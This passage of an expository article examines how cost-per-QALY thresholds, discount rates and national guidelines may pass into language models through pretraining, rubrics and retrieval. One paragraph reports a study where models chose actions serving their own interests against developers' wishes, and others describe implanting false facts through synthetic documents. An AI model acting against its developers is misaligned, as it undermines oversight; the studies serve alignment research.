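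The overall median is about four times the top of NICE's range, and Schlander and colleagues conclude that people would pay more than the thresholds in common use. Economists who study what the NHS gives up to fund new treatments reach the opposite conclusion. Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the NHS gained one QALY for about every £13,000 of extra spending on its existing services. On that estimate, the £9,000 for the invented drug could have bought other patients about 0.7 QALY, more than twice what the drug provides. Both groups could be right about the facts and still recommend very different thresholds, because people may well value a QALY at £150,000 while a fixed budget can buy one for £13,000.

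### Discount rates and benefits that nobody prices

Benefits often arrive long after the spending. Analysts therefore apply a discount rate, which makes a benefit count for less with each year of delay. At a rate of *r*, a benefit *t* years away is worth 1 / (1 + *r*)^*t* as much as the same benefit today.

| Discount rate | Who has used it | Weight of a death prevented in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
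| 2% | US agencies, under guidance issued in 2023 | 0.55 |
| 3% | UK, under the change announced in 2026; US agencies, as their lower rate | 0.41 |
| 3.5% | UK, since 2003 | 0.36 |
| 7% | US agencies, as their higher rate | 0.13 |

In February 2026, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* still put the British discount rate at 3.5% after inflation. After an independent review, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), the Treasury decided to lower it to 3%, according to York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*. American agencies had used rates of 3% and 7% since 2003. The Biden administration replaced both with 2% in 2023, and the Trump administration ordered a return to the older guidance in 2025. To justify the same spending, a rule has to prevent about four times as many deaths in 30 years' time at a 7% rate as at a 2%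 rate.

The British rate is partly a forecast of how fast people's consumption will grow and partly a value judgement about how much less a later benefit matters. Hayden Holmes, a health economist at York Health Economics Consortium, adds that people can't save or trade health as they can money, so it is debatable whether the two should have the same rate.

A regulator can also decline to put a dollar value on a benefit. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying its estimates were too uncertain. Avoided deaths had often been the largest benefit in its analyses of clean-air rules. The agency can still report how many tonnes of pollution a rule prevents, but an effect without a dollar value counts as zero in a comparison of dollar totals. A model trained only on the newer analyses would not encounter the dollar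 values that the older ones put on those deaths.

### How much care models order

AI systems recommended more expensive care than doctors did in a study by Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). This is the opposite of what would be expected if the systems had absorbed a health service's concern for its budget. The researchers gave 24 systems the presenting information from 200 real American outpatient and emergency visits, then priced the tests and referrals in each system's plan at 2026 Medicare rates. The systems' plans cost $314 per visit on average, compared with $97 for the treating doctors' plans. Extra tests and extra referrals contributed about equally to the difference. The systems also recommended nearly twice as many new medications.

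Most of the difference came from visits that needed little testing. In the two thirds of visits where the doctor ordered no tests, every system recommended some, often a standard panel. Systems built for medicine were no more restrained than general chatbots. When the researchers told the systems to be cost-conscious, the gap narrowed but did not close, so the systems can evidently economise somewhat but don't do so by default.

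These figures can't be converted into a willingness to pay, because nobody measured how much health the extra care would have produced. If the additional $217 per visit gained patients an average of 0.01 QALY, the extra care cost $21,700 per QALY, which NICE would accept. At 0.001 QALY, it cost $217,000 per QALY. The models' extra spending may also reflect a lower tolerance than the doctors' for the risk of missing a disease, rather than a higher willingness to pay for health. And a doctor who has examined the patient, and can ask them to come back next week, may need fewer tests than a model working only from a note.

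Other evidence on cost is mixed. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) cites a primary care study in which doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI. But *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites reports that models choose tests with more attention to cost than doctors do, and that an AI "diagnostic orchestrator" was more accurate at lower cost. Microsoft's system of that name, MAI-DxO, has one of its simulated doctors veto expensive tests that are unlikely to help, so its attention to cost comes at least partly from its designers.

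A model's diagnostic skill also affects how much it spends. *MedAction* (2026) compares three models that ordered tests step by step on the same 100 difficult cases. The cheapest, Qwen3.5-27B, spent $841 per case and got 46% of the diagnoses right. OpenAI's o3-mini spent $1,162 and got 62%. A version of the Qwen model with further training in diagnosis spent $1,011 and got 70%. The original Qwen model spent less mainly because it stopped after about three rounds of tests, compared with about four for the other two. Its low spending is therefore not evidence that it gave more weight to cost. The trained version's advantage over o3-mini probably reflects better choices of test.

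### Equal shares, need and the cost of rare diseases

Models seem much more careful with money in a study of rare diseases. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 short cases. GPT-4.1 drafted the cases from databases of real diseases, and human reviewers checked them. Each case ended in a choice between two defensible actions that served different ethical principles, such as respecting the patient's wishes, helping the patient, avoiding harm, or justice. The models weren't told which principle each action served, and answered only "A" or "B". When one of the actions served justice, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, a higher rate than for any other principle.

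Zhao and colleagues then sorted the justice choices by type. The largest group fell under equality, with fewer under need (giving priority to sicker patients) or equity (correcting for barriers such as distance or language). They conclude that models favour equal distribution over need. But their definition of equality includes the question of whether therapies that cost, for example, $2 million a year are justifiable when they take a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model that chose "equality" may simply have rejected a therapy as too expensive. The cases also set justice against other principles, so the ranking of equality above need does not come from comparing the two directly.

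The result also depends on who is deciding. On the justice cases, 324 of the GPT models' 357 answers concerned a decision by a committee, and only six concerned a decision by an individual. On cases that involved autonomy, the odds that these models would choose the action respecting the patient's wishes were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. This may be why models looked more extravagant in the Stanford study, where they planned care for one patient as a doctor does, than in this one, where they mostly advised a committee with a budget. GPT-4 likewise changed its answer about growth hormone when it responded as the insurer.

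Neither result is good evidence that models inherited NICE's trade-off. Ordering three times as much care as doctors do is hard to reconcile with a strict limit on cost per QALY. It fits better with models having learned from American recommendations that leave cost out, textbooks that list every test for a symptom, or rubrics that give points for each test and deduct none for expense. It could also have nothing to do with any document's values, if human raters preferred longer, more thorough answers.

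The rare-disease study is harder to interpret. NICE accepts a cost per QALY up to ten times higher for ultra-rare diseases, so a model that copied it should accept unusually high costs for them. But a therapy that costs $2 million a year and works only while the patient takes it can add at most about one QALY a year. Its cost per QALY is therefore at least about $2 million, roughly five times NICE's highest threshold, so NICE would refuse it too.

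The models could also have learned to prefer equal shares from ordinary writing about fairness. The 614 Dutch adults surveyed by Meulman and colleagues preferred health programmes that benefited richer and poorer people equally, even over those that favoured the poor. But equal benefit across income groups is not the same as equal shares of a budget, and Zhao and colleagues did not give people the cases they gave the models. In another allocation problem, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that models' priorities differed from people's.

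None of these studies changed the documents a model had learned from or estimated its willingness to pay for a QALY. The general exchange rates between lives that researchers have elicited from models do not measure this either, because they compare lives with each other and not with a health budget. A more revealing test would use treatments that cost between £35,000 and £100,000 per QALY. NICE would normally pay for such a treatment if the disease was ultra-rare and refuse if it was common. A model that had learned NICE's trade-off would do the same, while one that simply rejected expensive treatments would refuse in both cases.

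## How a trade-off passes from documents into a model

A model that refuses to recommend a treatment costing £50,000 per QALY may have learned this from NICE's decisions, but the refusal alone doesn't show it. A model has inherited a judgement from documents if different documents would have led it to a different judgement. Suppose a developer trained two models in the same way on text that was identical, except that every guideline, news report and exam question put the statin cut-off at 10% in one collection and 5% in the other. The models have inherited the cut-off if the first starts recommending statins at 10% and the second at 5%, but not if both start at 8%.

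Partial inheritance is also possible, and a simple ratio describes it:

degree of inheritance = change in the model's threshold / change in the documents' threshold

If the documents' cut-off falls from 10% to 5% and the model's falls from 10% to 7%, the degree of inheritance is 3 / 5, or 0.6. The closest existing experiments used values unrelated to medicine or regulation.

### What does not count as inheritance

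A model can quote a threshold without applying it. In Johnson and Gaissmaier's tests, GPT-5.5 could name the Task Force's grade for nearly every recommendation, but with some wordings of the question, its advice to patients matched the grade less often.

A model can also agree with a guideline by coincidence. The American panel got its 3% statin cut-off partly by counting one new case of diabetes as equal to one heart attack or stroke. A model trained only on the trial results could make the same calculation and reach the same figure. It would have inherited nothing from the guideline, because a different guideline would not have changed its answer.

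Other preferences come from the people who train the model. A contractor who hates taking pills might mark down answers that recommend statins, and the model would then learn the contractor's trade-off. If the contractor instead marks answers by the guideline, the model inherits the trade-off of the panel that wrote it, because a different guideline would have led to different marks.

Developers can also add values during pre-training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists five projects that mixed synthetic documents into pre-training or the stage just after it to instil values the researchers wanted. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes adding first-person reflections on values to about 10% of a model's pre-training documents. A value that dates from pre-training therefore didn't necessarily come from ordinary documents.

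### Imitating recommendations

The simplest route is imitation. A model that has seen many sentences advising statins at a 7.5% risk becomes more likely to produce another one. Medical models do encounter such sentences. Kaul and Khurshid looked at the training data of 20 medical models, of which 16 had learned from text and four only from patients' electronic records. Guidelines were in the training data of 14 of the 16, though for some of these they assume this because the model learned from a large crawl of the web.

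Imitation can turn a disagreement into a unanimous answer. Suppose 60% of documents about a certain kind of patient advise treatment and 40% advise against it. During pre-training, the model assigns a probability *q* to "treat". It incurs a penalty of −ln *q* each time the next document advises treatment, and −ln(1 − *q*) each time it doesn't. The average penalty is

−0.6 × ln *q* − 0.4 × ln(1 − *q*)

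which is lowest at *q* = 0.6. A faithful predictor would therefore answer "treat" 60% of the time. But if the software always picks the likeliest answer, the model answers "treat" every time. Many chatbots pick answers partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results, so the model answers "treat" 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69% of the time.

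The 60% is a share of documents, not experts. One panel's advice counts many times if newspapers and textbooks repeat it. If American bodies wrote most of the documents, a model could end up giving only their advice. This mechanism is also one possible explanation for why Avnat and colleagues' simulated doctors disagreed with each other less than real doctors did.

Real models do more than match frequencies. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models of up to three billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) trained on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. If the models had only matched frequencies, they would have favoured the correct solution half the time, but they tended to prefer it. As the title suggests, this may be because correct solutions follow common rules and unrelated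 mistakes don't. A trade-off has no correct solution in this sense, but if consistency helps, an organisation that applies one cut-off in all its documents might influence a model more than its share of the text would suggest.

The best evidence that pre-training text changes a finished model's choices concerns how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), varying only the material about AI. They then asked each model to choose between two actions, one of which served the AI's own interests against its developers' wishes. The model trained on unaltered text chose the self-serving action 45% of the time, compared with 9% when synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1% of the text. On questions about situations the added documents had not specifically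 covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model was not just repeating scenes it had seen. Documents about badly behaved AI had a much weaker effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the first set of questions and leaving it unchanged on the second.

All the models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the extra documents about good behaviour chose the self-serving action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. This is close to the ideal experiment because only the documents differed. But the documents described AI systems, and the researchers told the models that they were AI systems, whereas a guideline describes what doctors should do.

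### How qualifiers disappear

A recommendation can lose its qualifiers as people and models repeat it. WHO's panel made a conditional recommendation that GLP-1 drugs "may be used" for obesity. A headline might shorten that to "WHO backs weight-loss drugs", and a model that learned from the headline might tell a patient that WHO recommends the drugs. If each retelling has a 70% chance of keeping the qualifier, about 34% of copies (0.7³) would still have it after three retellings.

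Dropping the word "conditional" from a recommendation removes the panel's acknowledgement that patients' values differ. If 40% of patients would decline the treatment, an unqualified "take it" is the wrong advice for them.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: replacing a quantity with a general claim, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models did so least often. For clinical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those experts wrote for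 a medical news service.

Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo for accuracy did not help. Its summaries of 200 abstracts contained 14 more broad conclusions than the originals when the researchers only asked for a summary, and 31 more when they told it to avoid inaccuracies. All the models tested date from March 2025 or earlier. The totals also count changes of tense, which are much smaller faults than invented recommendations, so they overstate how often a summary alters a trade-off. The most common change, replacing quantities with general claims, does affect trade-offs. A reader who learns that statins "prevent heart attacks", but not how many, can't weigh the benefit against taking a daily pill.

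Johnson and Gaissmaier found that models that advise patients often seem to do the opposite and hedge. But general caution does not replace the missing qualifier. If a model adds "talk to your doctor" to strong and conditional recommendations alike, the patient still can't tell which kind the panel made.

### Inferring a rule that nobody stated

A model might learn a cut-off that isn't written in any document. Suppose that in thousands of case reports, doctors prescribe statins to patients with risks of 11%, 13% and 16% but not to patients with risks of 6%, 8% and 9%. Together the reports imply a cut-off of about 10%.

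Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, showed that models can make this kind of inference. They trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between a place called "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 km away. No example identified the place, but the model could often work out that it was Paris and answer questions about its country and food. In another test, models trained on the results of individual coin flips could report the coin's bias, such as a 70% chance of heads. The coin is a closer analogy to a trade-off, because no single flip reveals the bias.

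The ability was unreliable for more complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so current models may do better still. GPT-3.5 did much worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training on them, though they did not let it reason step by step. A model may therefore learn a rule from thousands of training examples but miss it when a user pastes in a few dozen.

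In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether a model can pick up an unstated value. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on a few thousand synthetic documents, many in the style of institutional reports. The documents treated animal welfare as a normal part of competent decision-making but contained no instruction to care about animals. The model scored 55.7% on a 26-question test of concern for animals, compared with 44.8% for a model trained on similar documents about urban density. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the animal documents and marked the answers, so shared phrasing may explain part of the gap. The documents had more effect when they presented concern for animals as typical of AI assistants. Guidelines rarely mention AI assistants, so they may influence models less than the documents used by Brazilek and Tidmarsh or by Tice and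 colleagues.

The two studies differ on how long the effect lasts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also compared a model trained on their documents with one trained on questions and answers about animals. The first model initially scored much higher (77% to 40%), but after 5,000 examples of unrelated post-training the two scored almost the same. Tice and colleagues found that the effect of their documents survived far more post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training matters, because in some of their experiments they added the documents to a model that had already been through post-training. The amount of text may matter too, since Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text, roughly a thousand times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh. Guidelines enter a model's training early, as the documents did in Tice and colleagues' study, but they probably make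 up much less than 1% of its training text.

A model can infer a cut-off only if the documents include the quantity it applies to. Most accounts of NICE's decisions leave out the cost per QALY, so a model trained on thousands of them might learn which kinds of drug NICE refuses without learning its cost-per-QALY threshold.

### Sources that look authoritative

If documents disagree, a model might learn more from those that look reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this using made-up aliases for famous people. They trained a model on statements about who each alias referred to, and marked each statement with one of two random strings that stood for its source. Statements with the first string always fitted the rest of the training data, while statements with the second never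 did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same strings but no evidence about which were true. The model's answers then relied more on new statements from the previously reliable source.

The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew with the size of the model. But when asked directly who an alias was, the model did better on statements with a completely new string than on statements with the reliable one, which is hard to explain.

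In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that a document's apparent authority had little effect on what a model learned from it. They taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact. Rewriting the documents to cite famous institutions, invented institutions or none made no difference to how well the model learned the facts. It mattered more that the documents stated the fact clearly and agreed with each other. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, however, found appeals to trusted institutions especially effective.

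These results may be compatible. The documents in Slocum and colleagues' study all supported the same false fact, so the model did not have to choose between sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model had seen evidence that one source was better. Statin guidelines with different cut-offs are more like the second situation, but none of these studies tested conflicting recommendations.

Besides having prestige, guidelines state their advice directly, and leaflets, exam questions and news reports repeat it in many forms. Slocum and colleagues increased the variety of the documents they used to train a model on a false fact, while keeping the number of documents fixed. The model's answers to direct questions about the fact barely changed, but it used the fact much more in related tasks. A cut-off that appears in many kinds of document may therefore be more likely to affect the advice a model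 gives, not just what it can quote.

### Ratings and rubrics

Post-training starts with example answers, which can change a model's stances quickly. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained small Llama and Qwen models on two sets of examples and tracked how they answered questions on subjects such as immigration. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on the other set made it more supportive of immigration instead. A model can evidently pick up a stance from another model's answers, which makes it harder to tell what came from the original documents.

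Training on people's preferences between answers usually changed less, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to express similar values. Exceptions included a 27-point rise in support on climate questions with one method. Bhatia and colleagues did not study pre-training, so their results don't show that post-training replaces everything a model learned before.

Pre-training can also affect the reward model, which scores answers during post-training and often starts out as an ordinary language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models based on Meta's Llama with others based on Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one to versions of "Love", even though the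 same developer had trained both on the same preferences. In the researchers' own experiments, training on about 100,000 preference comparisons removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not the difference between either of them and Qwen, a Chinese model.

Once a reward model or a rubric scores answers, training can magnify a small preference. In the standard mathematics, which Christian and colleagues set out, the effect on the choice between two answers is

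new odds = old odds × e^(*β* × difference in reward)

where *β* controls how strongly training favours higher rewards. Take the model that answers "treat" 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. If *β* is 1 and a rubric gives "treat" one extra point, the odds become 1.5 × 2.72 = 4.1 and the model answers "treat" 80% of the time. With two extra points, it does so 92% of the time. The rubric's author may have thought that treatment was only slightly better, or better for most patients but not all.

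Many rubric criteria agree with guidelines. HealthBench Professional tests models on 525 conversations that medical professionals started, using 1,135 criteria that clinicians set. Kaul and Khurshid set aside 150 criteria about matters such as formatting. Gemini 3 Flash checked the remaining 985 against guidelines and similar documents, and found a supporting passage for 881, or 89%. Kaul and Khurshid put the share at about 86% after allowing for an error rate of up to 3%. Another 28 criteria contradicted the relevant document.

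This figure measures agreement, which can occur without copying. A clinician may know from experience that a dose is dangerous, and a guideline may contain the same warning. Many criteria also concern facts rather than trade-offs, so 86% is closer to an upper limit on the share that could pass on a panel's trade-off. Still, 86% is well above the rate at which doctors follow guidelines in practice, which large studies find is only about 55% to 60%. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that clinicians defer to documents when grading an abstract case.

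Other tests often use guidelines as their standard too. Of 789 studies that tested language models on treatment decisions, 303 judged the answers against guidelines and 399 relied on human opinion. A test can pass a trade-off to a model only if developers train on its scores or use them to choose between versions of the model.

### Retrieval

Retrieval makes inheritance much easier to test, because a researcher can swap the document and ask again without retraining the model or tracing an answer back to its training text. Kaul and Khurshid did something similar with a real patient whose pancreatitis cleared up after treatment with ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. Given only the drug's official label, Google's Gemini accepted "ineffective" as the right answer. When they added the published report of the case, it chose "effective, with low certainty". It still answered "ineffective" for an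 invented patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol, so it was not simply following the new document. This test changed only the evidence, but a researcher could test a trade-off the same way, using two guidelines that agree on the evidence and differ on the cut-off.

Some medical systems retrieve guidelines by design. One part of Google's AMIE searches only for guidelines when planning treatment, and OpenEvidence, a search service for doctors, favours authoritative documents. Kaul and Khurshid gave OpenEvidence the case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure who was not taking her five medicines reliably. It proposed adding two more types of drug and raising the dose of a diuretic, and described the plan as "guideline-directed". Her doctor had treated her successfully by reducing the diuretic and simplifying her pills, without adding any drugs. The guidelines may have led OpenEvidence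 to give too little weight to the burden of taking many drugs, but the case doesn't prove this because nobody tested the same system without the guidelines.

A system may also retrieve documents that conflict. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about invented people, places and products, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models' answers generally matched government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals or social media accounts. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this. A model might therefore use an older cut-off repeated on several web pages instead of the one in an official guideline, though the researchers tested facts, not recommendations.

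It may be easier to argue a model out of a trade-off it read in a retrieved document than one it learned in training. Slocum and colleagues had another model argue against the false facts over four turns. Models that had learned the facts in training mostly held to them, while models that had only seen them in a prompt often gave them up. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes trying to close this gap by training models to accept any facts in a marked part of the prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still gave up the facts when challenged. If the same is true of trade-offs, a patient who objects to taking more pills will be more likely to change the model's advice when the guideline is in the prompt than when the model learned it in training.

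## National priorities and the tendency to follow American guidance

A model's training text contains guidelines from many countries, and these often disagree. The USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024) on breast cancer recommends a mammogram every two years for American women aged 40 to 74. In England, according to *Your guide to NHS breast screening*, a woman gets her first invitation between the ages of 50 and 53 and another every three years until she turns 71. A woman who followed the American schedule would have 18 mammograms by the age of 75, compared with seven for a woman who accepted every English invitation.

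### Why panels with the same trials disagree

Money and law account for some of the difference. The NHS pays for screening from a limited budget, and screening each extra age group requires more machines and staff. The Task Force leaves cost out of its grades. According to NEJM Clinician, the Task Force's B grade for screening from age 40 triggered wider insurance coverage.

Screening recommendations also depend on a country's disease rates. Until 2024 the Task Force advised women in their 40s to decide individually whether to start screening for breast cancer. It changed this advice partly because the disease had become more common among American women of that age, rising by an average of 2% a year from 2015 to 2019. It also noted that Black women are about 40% more likely than white women to die of breast cancer, and too often get aggressive cancers young. A panel in a country without these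 patterns could weigh benefits and harms as the Task Force does and still recommend starting screening at a later age.

British officials put more emphasis on overtreatment. The NHS guide describes the main risk of screening as finding a cancer that would never have caused harm, because the woman may then be treated for it. In June 2026 a health minister gave the House of Lords a similar reason for waiting for better evidence, according to Hansard's *Breast Cancer Screening* (2026). That evidence will come from AgeX, a very large trial of screening outside the usual ages. Oxford's Cancer Epidemiology Unit plans to publish the first results on deaths in 2027–28 and the final ones in 2032–33. For now, Britain has an independent panel's 2012 finding that screening had a significant benefit between the ages of about 50 and 70 and a "very uncertain" impact outside that range. The Task Force was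 willing to rely partly on computer modelling instead. How much proof to demand before acting is partly a value judgement, because waiting could also lead to deaths.

A finished trial doesn't always settle the argument over screening. Wise (2020), in *Breast cancer*, describes the reaction to the UK Age trial, which followed 160,921 women from about age 40. Some had a mammogram every year until they were 48, and the rest had usual care. The researchers concluded that screening from 40 "can save lives" with little extra overdiagnosis. Critics thought the same results showed the opposite, and pointed out that treatment had improved greatly since the trial began.

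American organisations also disagree with each other. HealthDay (2026) reports that in April 2026 the American College of Physicians recommended a mammogram every two years from age 50 to 74, and that two radiologists' societies replied that women should have one every year from 40. The College drew on systematic reviews that the Task Force also used, and on reviews from Canadian and European bodies. According to the North Dallas Gazette (2026), the College advised women in their 40s to discuss screening with a doctor because it thought that harms such as false alarms and overdiagnosis might outweigh the uncertain benefits.

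| Body | Ages | Interval | Mammograms by age 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American radiologists' societies | From 40 | 1 year | 35 |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 40 to 74 | 2 years | 18 |
| American College of Physicians | 50 to 74 | 2 years | 13 |
| NHS in England | 50–53 to 71 | 3 years | 7 |

The College's starting age is closer to the NHS's than to the Task Force's, so nationality explains only part of the pattern. The Task Force may also change. Scientific American reported that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, vowed in April 2026 to remake it. The Task Force's 2024 recommendation on mammograms was still on its website in August.

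### Differences of fact and differences of value

Two countries can make different screening recommendations even when they weigh benefits and harms the same way. Suppose two panels both accept up to 100 false alarms to prevent one death. Screening 1,000 women causes 150 false alarms in either country, but it prevents two deaths where the disease is common and only one where it is rare. That is 75 false alarms per death prevented in the first country and 150 in the second, so only the first country's panel recommends screening. If that panel accepted only 50 false alarms per death prevented, neither panel would recommend screening, even though their values differed.

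Budgets, equipment and laws are harder to classify as facts or value judgements. A panel has to treat a shortage of scanners as a fact, but a government decided how many to buy. Likewise, American officials have to treat the ban on using a cost-per-QALY threshold in Medicare as a fact, but Congress made a value judgement when it passed the ban.

In osteoporosis guidelines, the trade-off can take a lot of work to find. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) compare the American guidelines with those of German-speaking countries. Both aim to identify people with a high risk of fracture. The American guidelines combine bone density with FRAX, a calculator with about ten variables. The German-language ones use a more detailed tool with bone density, sex, age and about 50 other variables. Bui and colleagues consider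 these differences subtle, and attribute them to social and economic conditions and subjective preferences as well as evidence.

The trade-off is in the level of risk at which treatment starts, whereas the number of variables in a calculator is mostly a question of method. For people with moderately low bone density, American guidelines generally recommend drugs once the ten-year risk of a hip fracture reaches 3%. Economists derived that figure in 2008 from a cost-effectiveness analysis that assumed a willingness to pay $60,000 per QALY. The German-language guideline of 2023 estimates risk over three years, so its percentages must be converted before they can be compared with the American ones. FRAX also uses each country's own rates of fracture and death, so factual differences between Germany and the United States can give the same woman different scores.

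Statins for people with type 2 diabetes are a clearer case. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a 46-year-old woman with diabetes whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 4.5%. American guidelines recommend a statin for people with diabetes aged 40 to 75, whatever their calculated risk. NICE recommends routinely offering one at a risk of 10% or more, so she would not normally get one in England. If a statin cuts her risk by a quarter, doctors would have to treat about 89 women like her for ten years to prevent one event, compared with 40 people at NICE's cut-off. The two bodies may disagree partly about facts, because the American panel may think a ten-year score understates the danger of having diabetes for decades. But much of the gap seems to be about how many people should take a daily pill to prevent one event.

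### Watson for Oncology

A decade ago, hospitals could already buy software with another country's medical preferences built in. In 2012, IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York began developing Watson for Oncology, which sorted a cancer patient's treatment options into recommended, worth considering and not recommended. The New York doctors trained it on cases, many of them invented, and on the treatments they preferred. IBM sold it to hospitals in several countries, including India, Thailand and South Korea.

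In 2017 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the news site STAT reported complaints from doctors outside the United States that the advice of IBM's Watson for Oncology favoured American patients and methods. A Danish hospital dropped the system after its doctors agreed with it in only about a third of cases. In 2019 Na Zhou and colleagues compared the system's advice with Chinese doctors' decisions for 362 patients. The two matched for 96% of ovarian cancers but only 12% of stomach cancers.

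Low agreement does not prove that the Chinese and American doctors had different values. East Asian hospitals often treat stomach cancer with S-1, an oral chemotherapy that American regulators have not approved, so a New York doctor would have had little reason to recommend it. Watson's users at least knew which hospital had trained it.

### Thirty conflicts over brain and spine scans

A doctor who asks a language model for advice usually can't tell which country's guidance is behind the answer. *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) tested this with imaging of the nervous system. Two neuroradiologists in Lille looked for situations where an American medical society and one elsewhere disagreed on whether, when or how to scan a patient, or which scan to use. They wrote 30 fictional cases in which American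 advice conflicted with advice from France, Britain, Canada or a European body.

Such conflicts often involve trade-offs between radiation, cost, speed and diagnostic detail. For a suspected stroke, American protocols favour CT, which quickly rules out bleeding so that doctors can give a clot-dissolving drug. French and Korean hospitals emphasise early MRI more, which helps find the cause and predict how the patient will do.

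The researchers gave the cases to OpenAI's GPT-o3, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. In the first test, the prompt contained only the case. In later tests, the researchers told the model to follow a named guideline, first the American one and then the other. Two specialists judged the answers. Each figure in the table is a number of cases out of 30.

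| Test | GPT-o3 | Mistral Large | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline named, English: chose US advice | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| No guideline named, French: chose US advice | 26 | 24 | 25 |
| Followed a named US guideline | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| Followed a named non-US guideline | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Named US guideline, with web search | 27 | 25 | 24 |
| Named non-US guideline, with web search | 24 | 19 | 15 |
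| Named US guideline, with document attached | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| Named non-US guideline, with document attached | 27 | 24 | 26 |

When a question is in English, a model that gives American advice could be making a reasonable guess about where the user works. That guess is less reasonable when the question is in French, yet the models still chose American advice in at least 24 French cases. Some of the alternatives were British, though, and a doctor writing in French would have no particular reason to follow those either. Repeating the questions a day later gave similar results.

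Telling a model to follow a foreign guideline worked in about a third of cases. Web search helped GPT-o3 most and DeepSeek R1 least, and attaching the guideline helped all three models. Bazerbachi and colleagues ran the search and attachment tests on the companies' public websites but ran the others through a programming interface, so differences between the two versions may account for some of the improvement.

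Google's MedGemma 1.5, a small specialised medical model released in January 2026, did worse. It chose the American advice in 19 of the 30 English cases and the foreign advice in none, and its other 11 answers matched neither guideline. When the prompt named a foreign guideline, the model followed it in one of 30 cases.

Bazerbachi and colleagues think the main cause is almost certainly the balance of the training data. Models from three continents all favoured American guidance, which makes it less likely that American engineers alone are responsible. American research is also the most cited in other countries' guidelines. Across 77 guidelines on lung cancer, it made up 30.6% of the citations, while no other country reached 15%. If American advice is the most common in the training data, a model that imitates the data could give that advice nearly every time. But the researchers didn't vary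 the training data, and the French and Chinese models could also have learned the habit from American models' answers.

A preference for certain scans could produce the same result. If American guidance usually called for the faster or more thorough scan, a model that favoured speed or thoroughness would appear to favour the United States. A fairer test would include equal numbers of cases in which American guidance recommended doing more and cases in which it recommended doing less.

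Grading may strengthen models' tendency to follow American guidance. Bui and colleagues describe research by Dey and colleagues on a chatbot that gives Indian women information about sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot lost marks on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with rubrics, because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States and its breastfeeding advice left out American federal law. A developer who used such rubrics as rewards would train a model to give Indian women American advice.

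### When the model knows where the patient is

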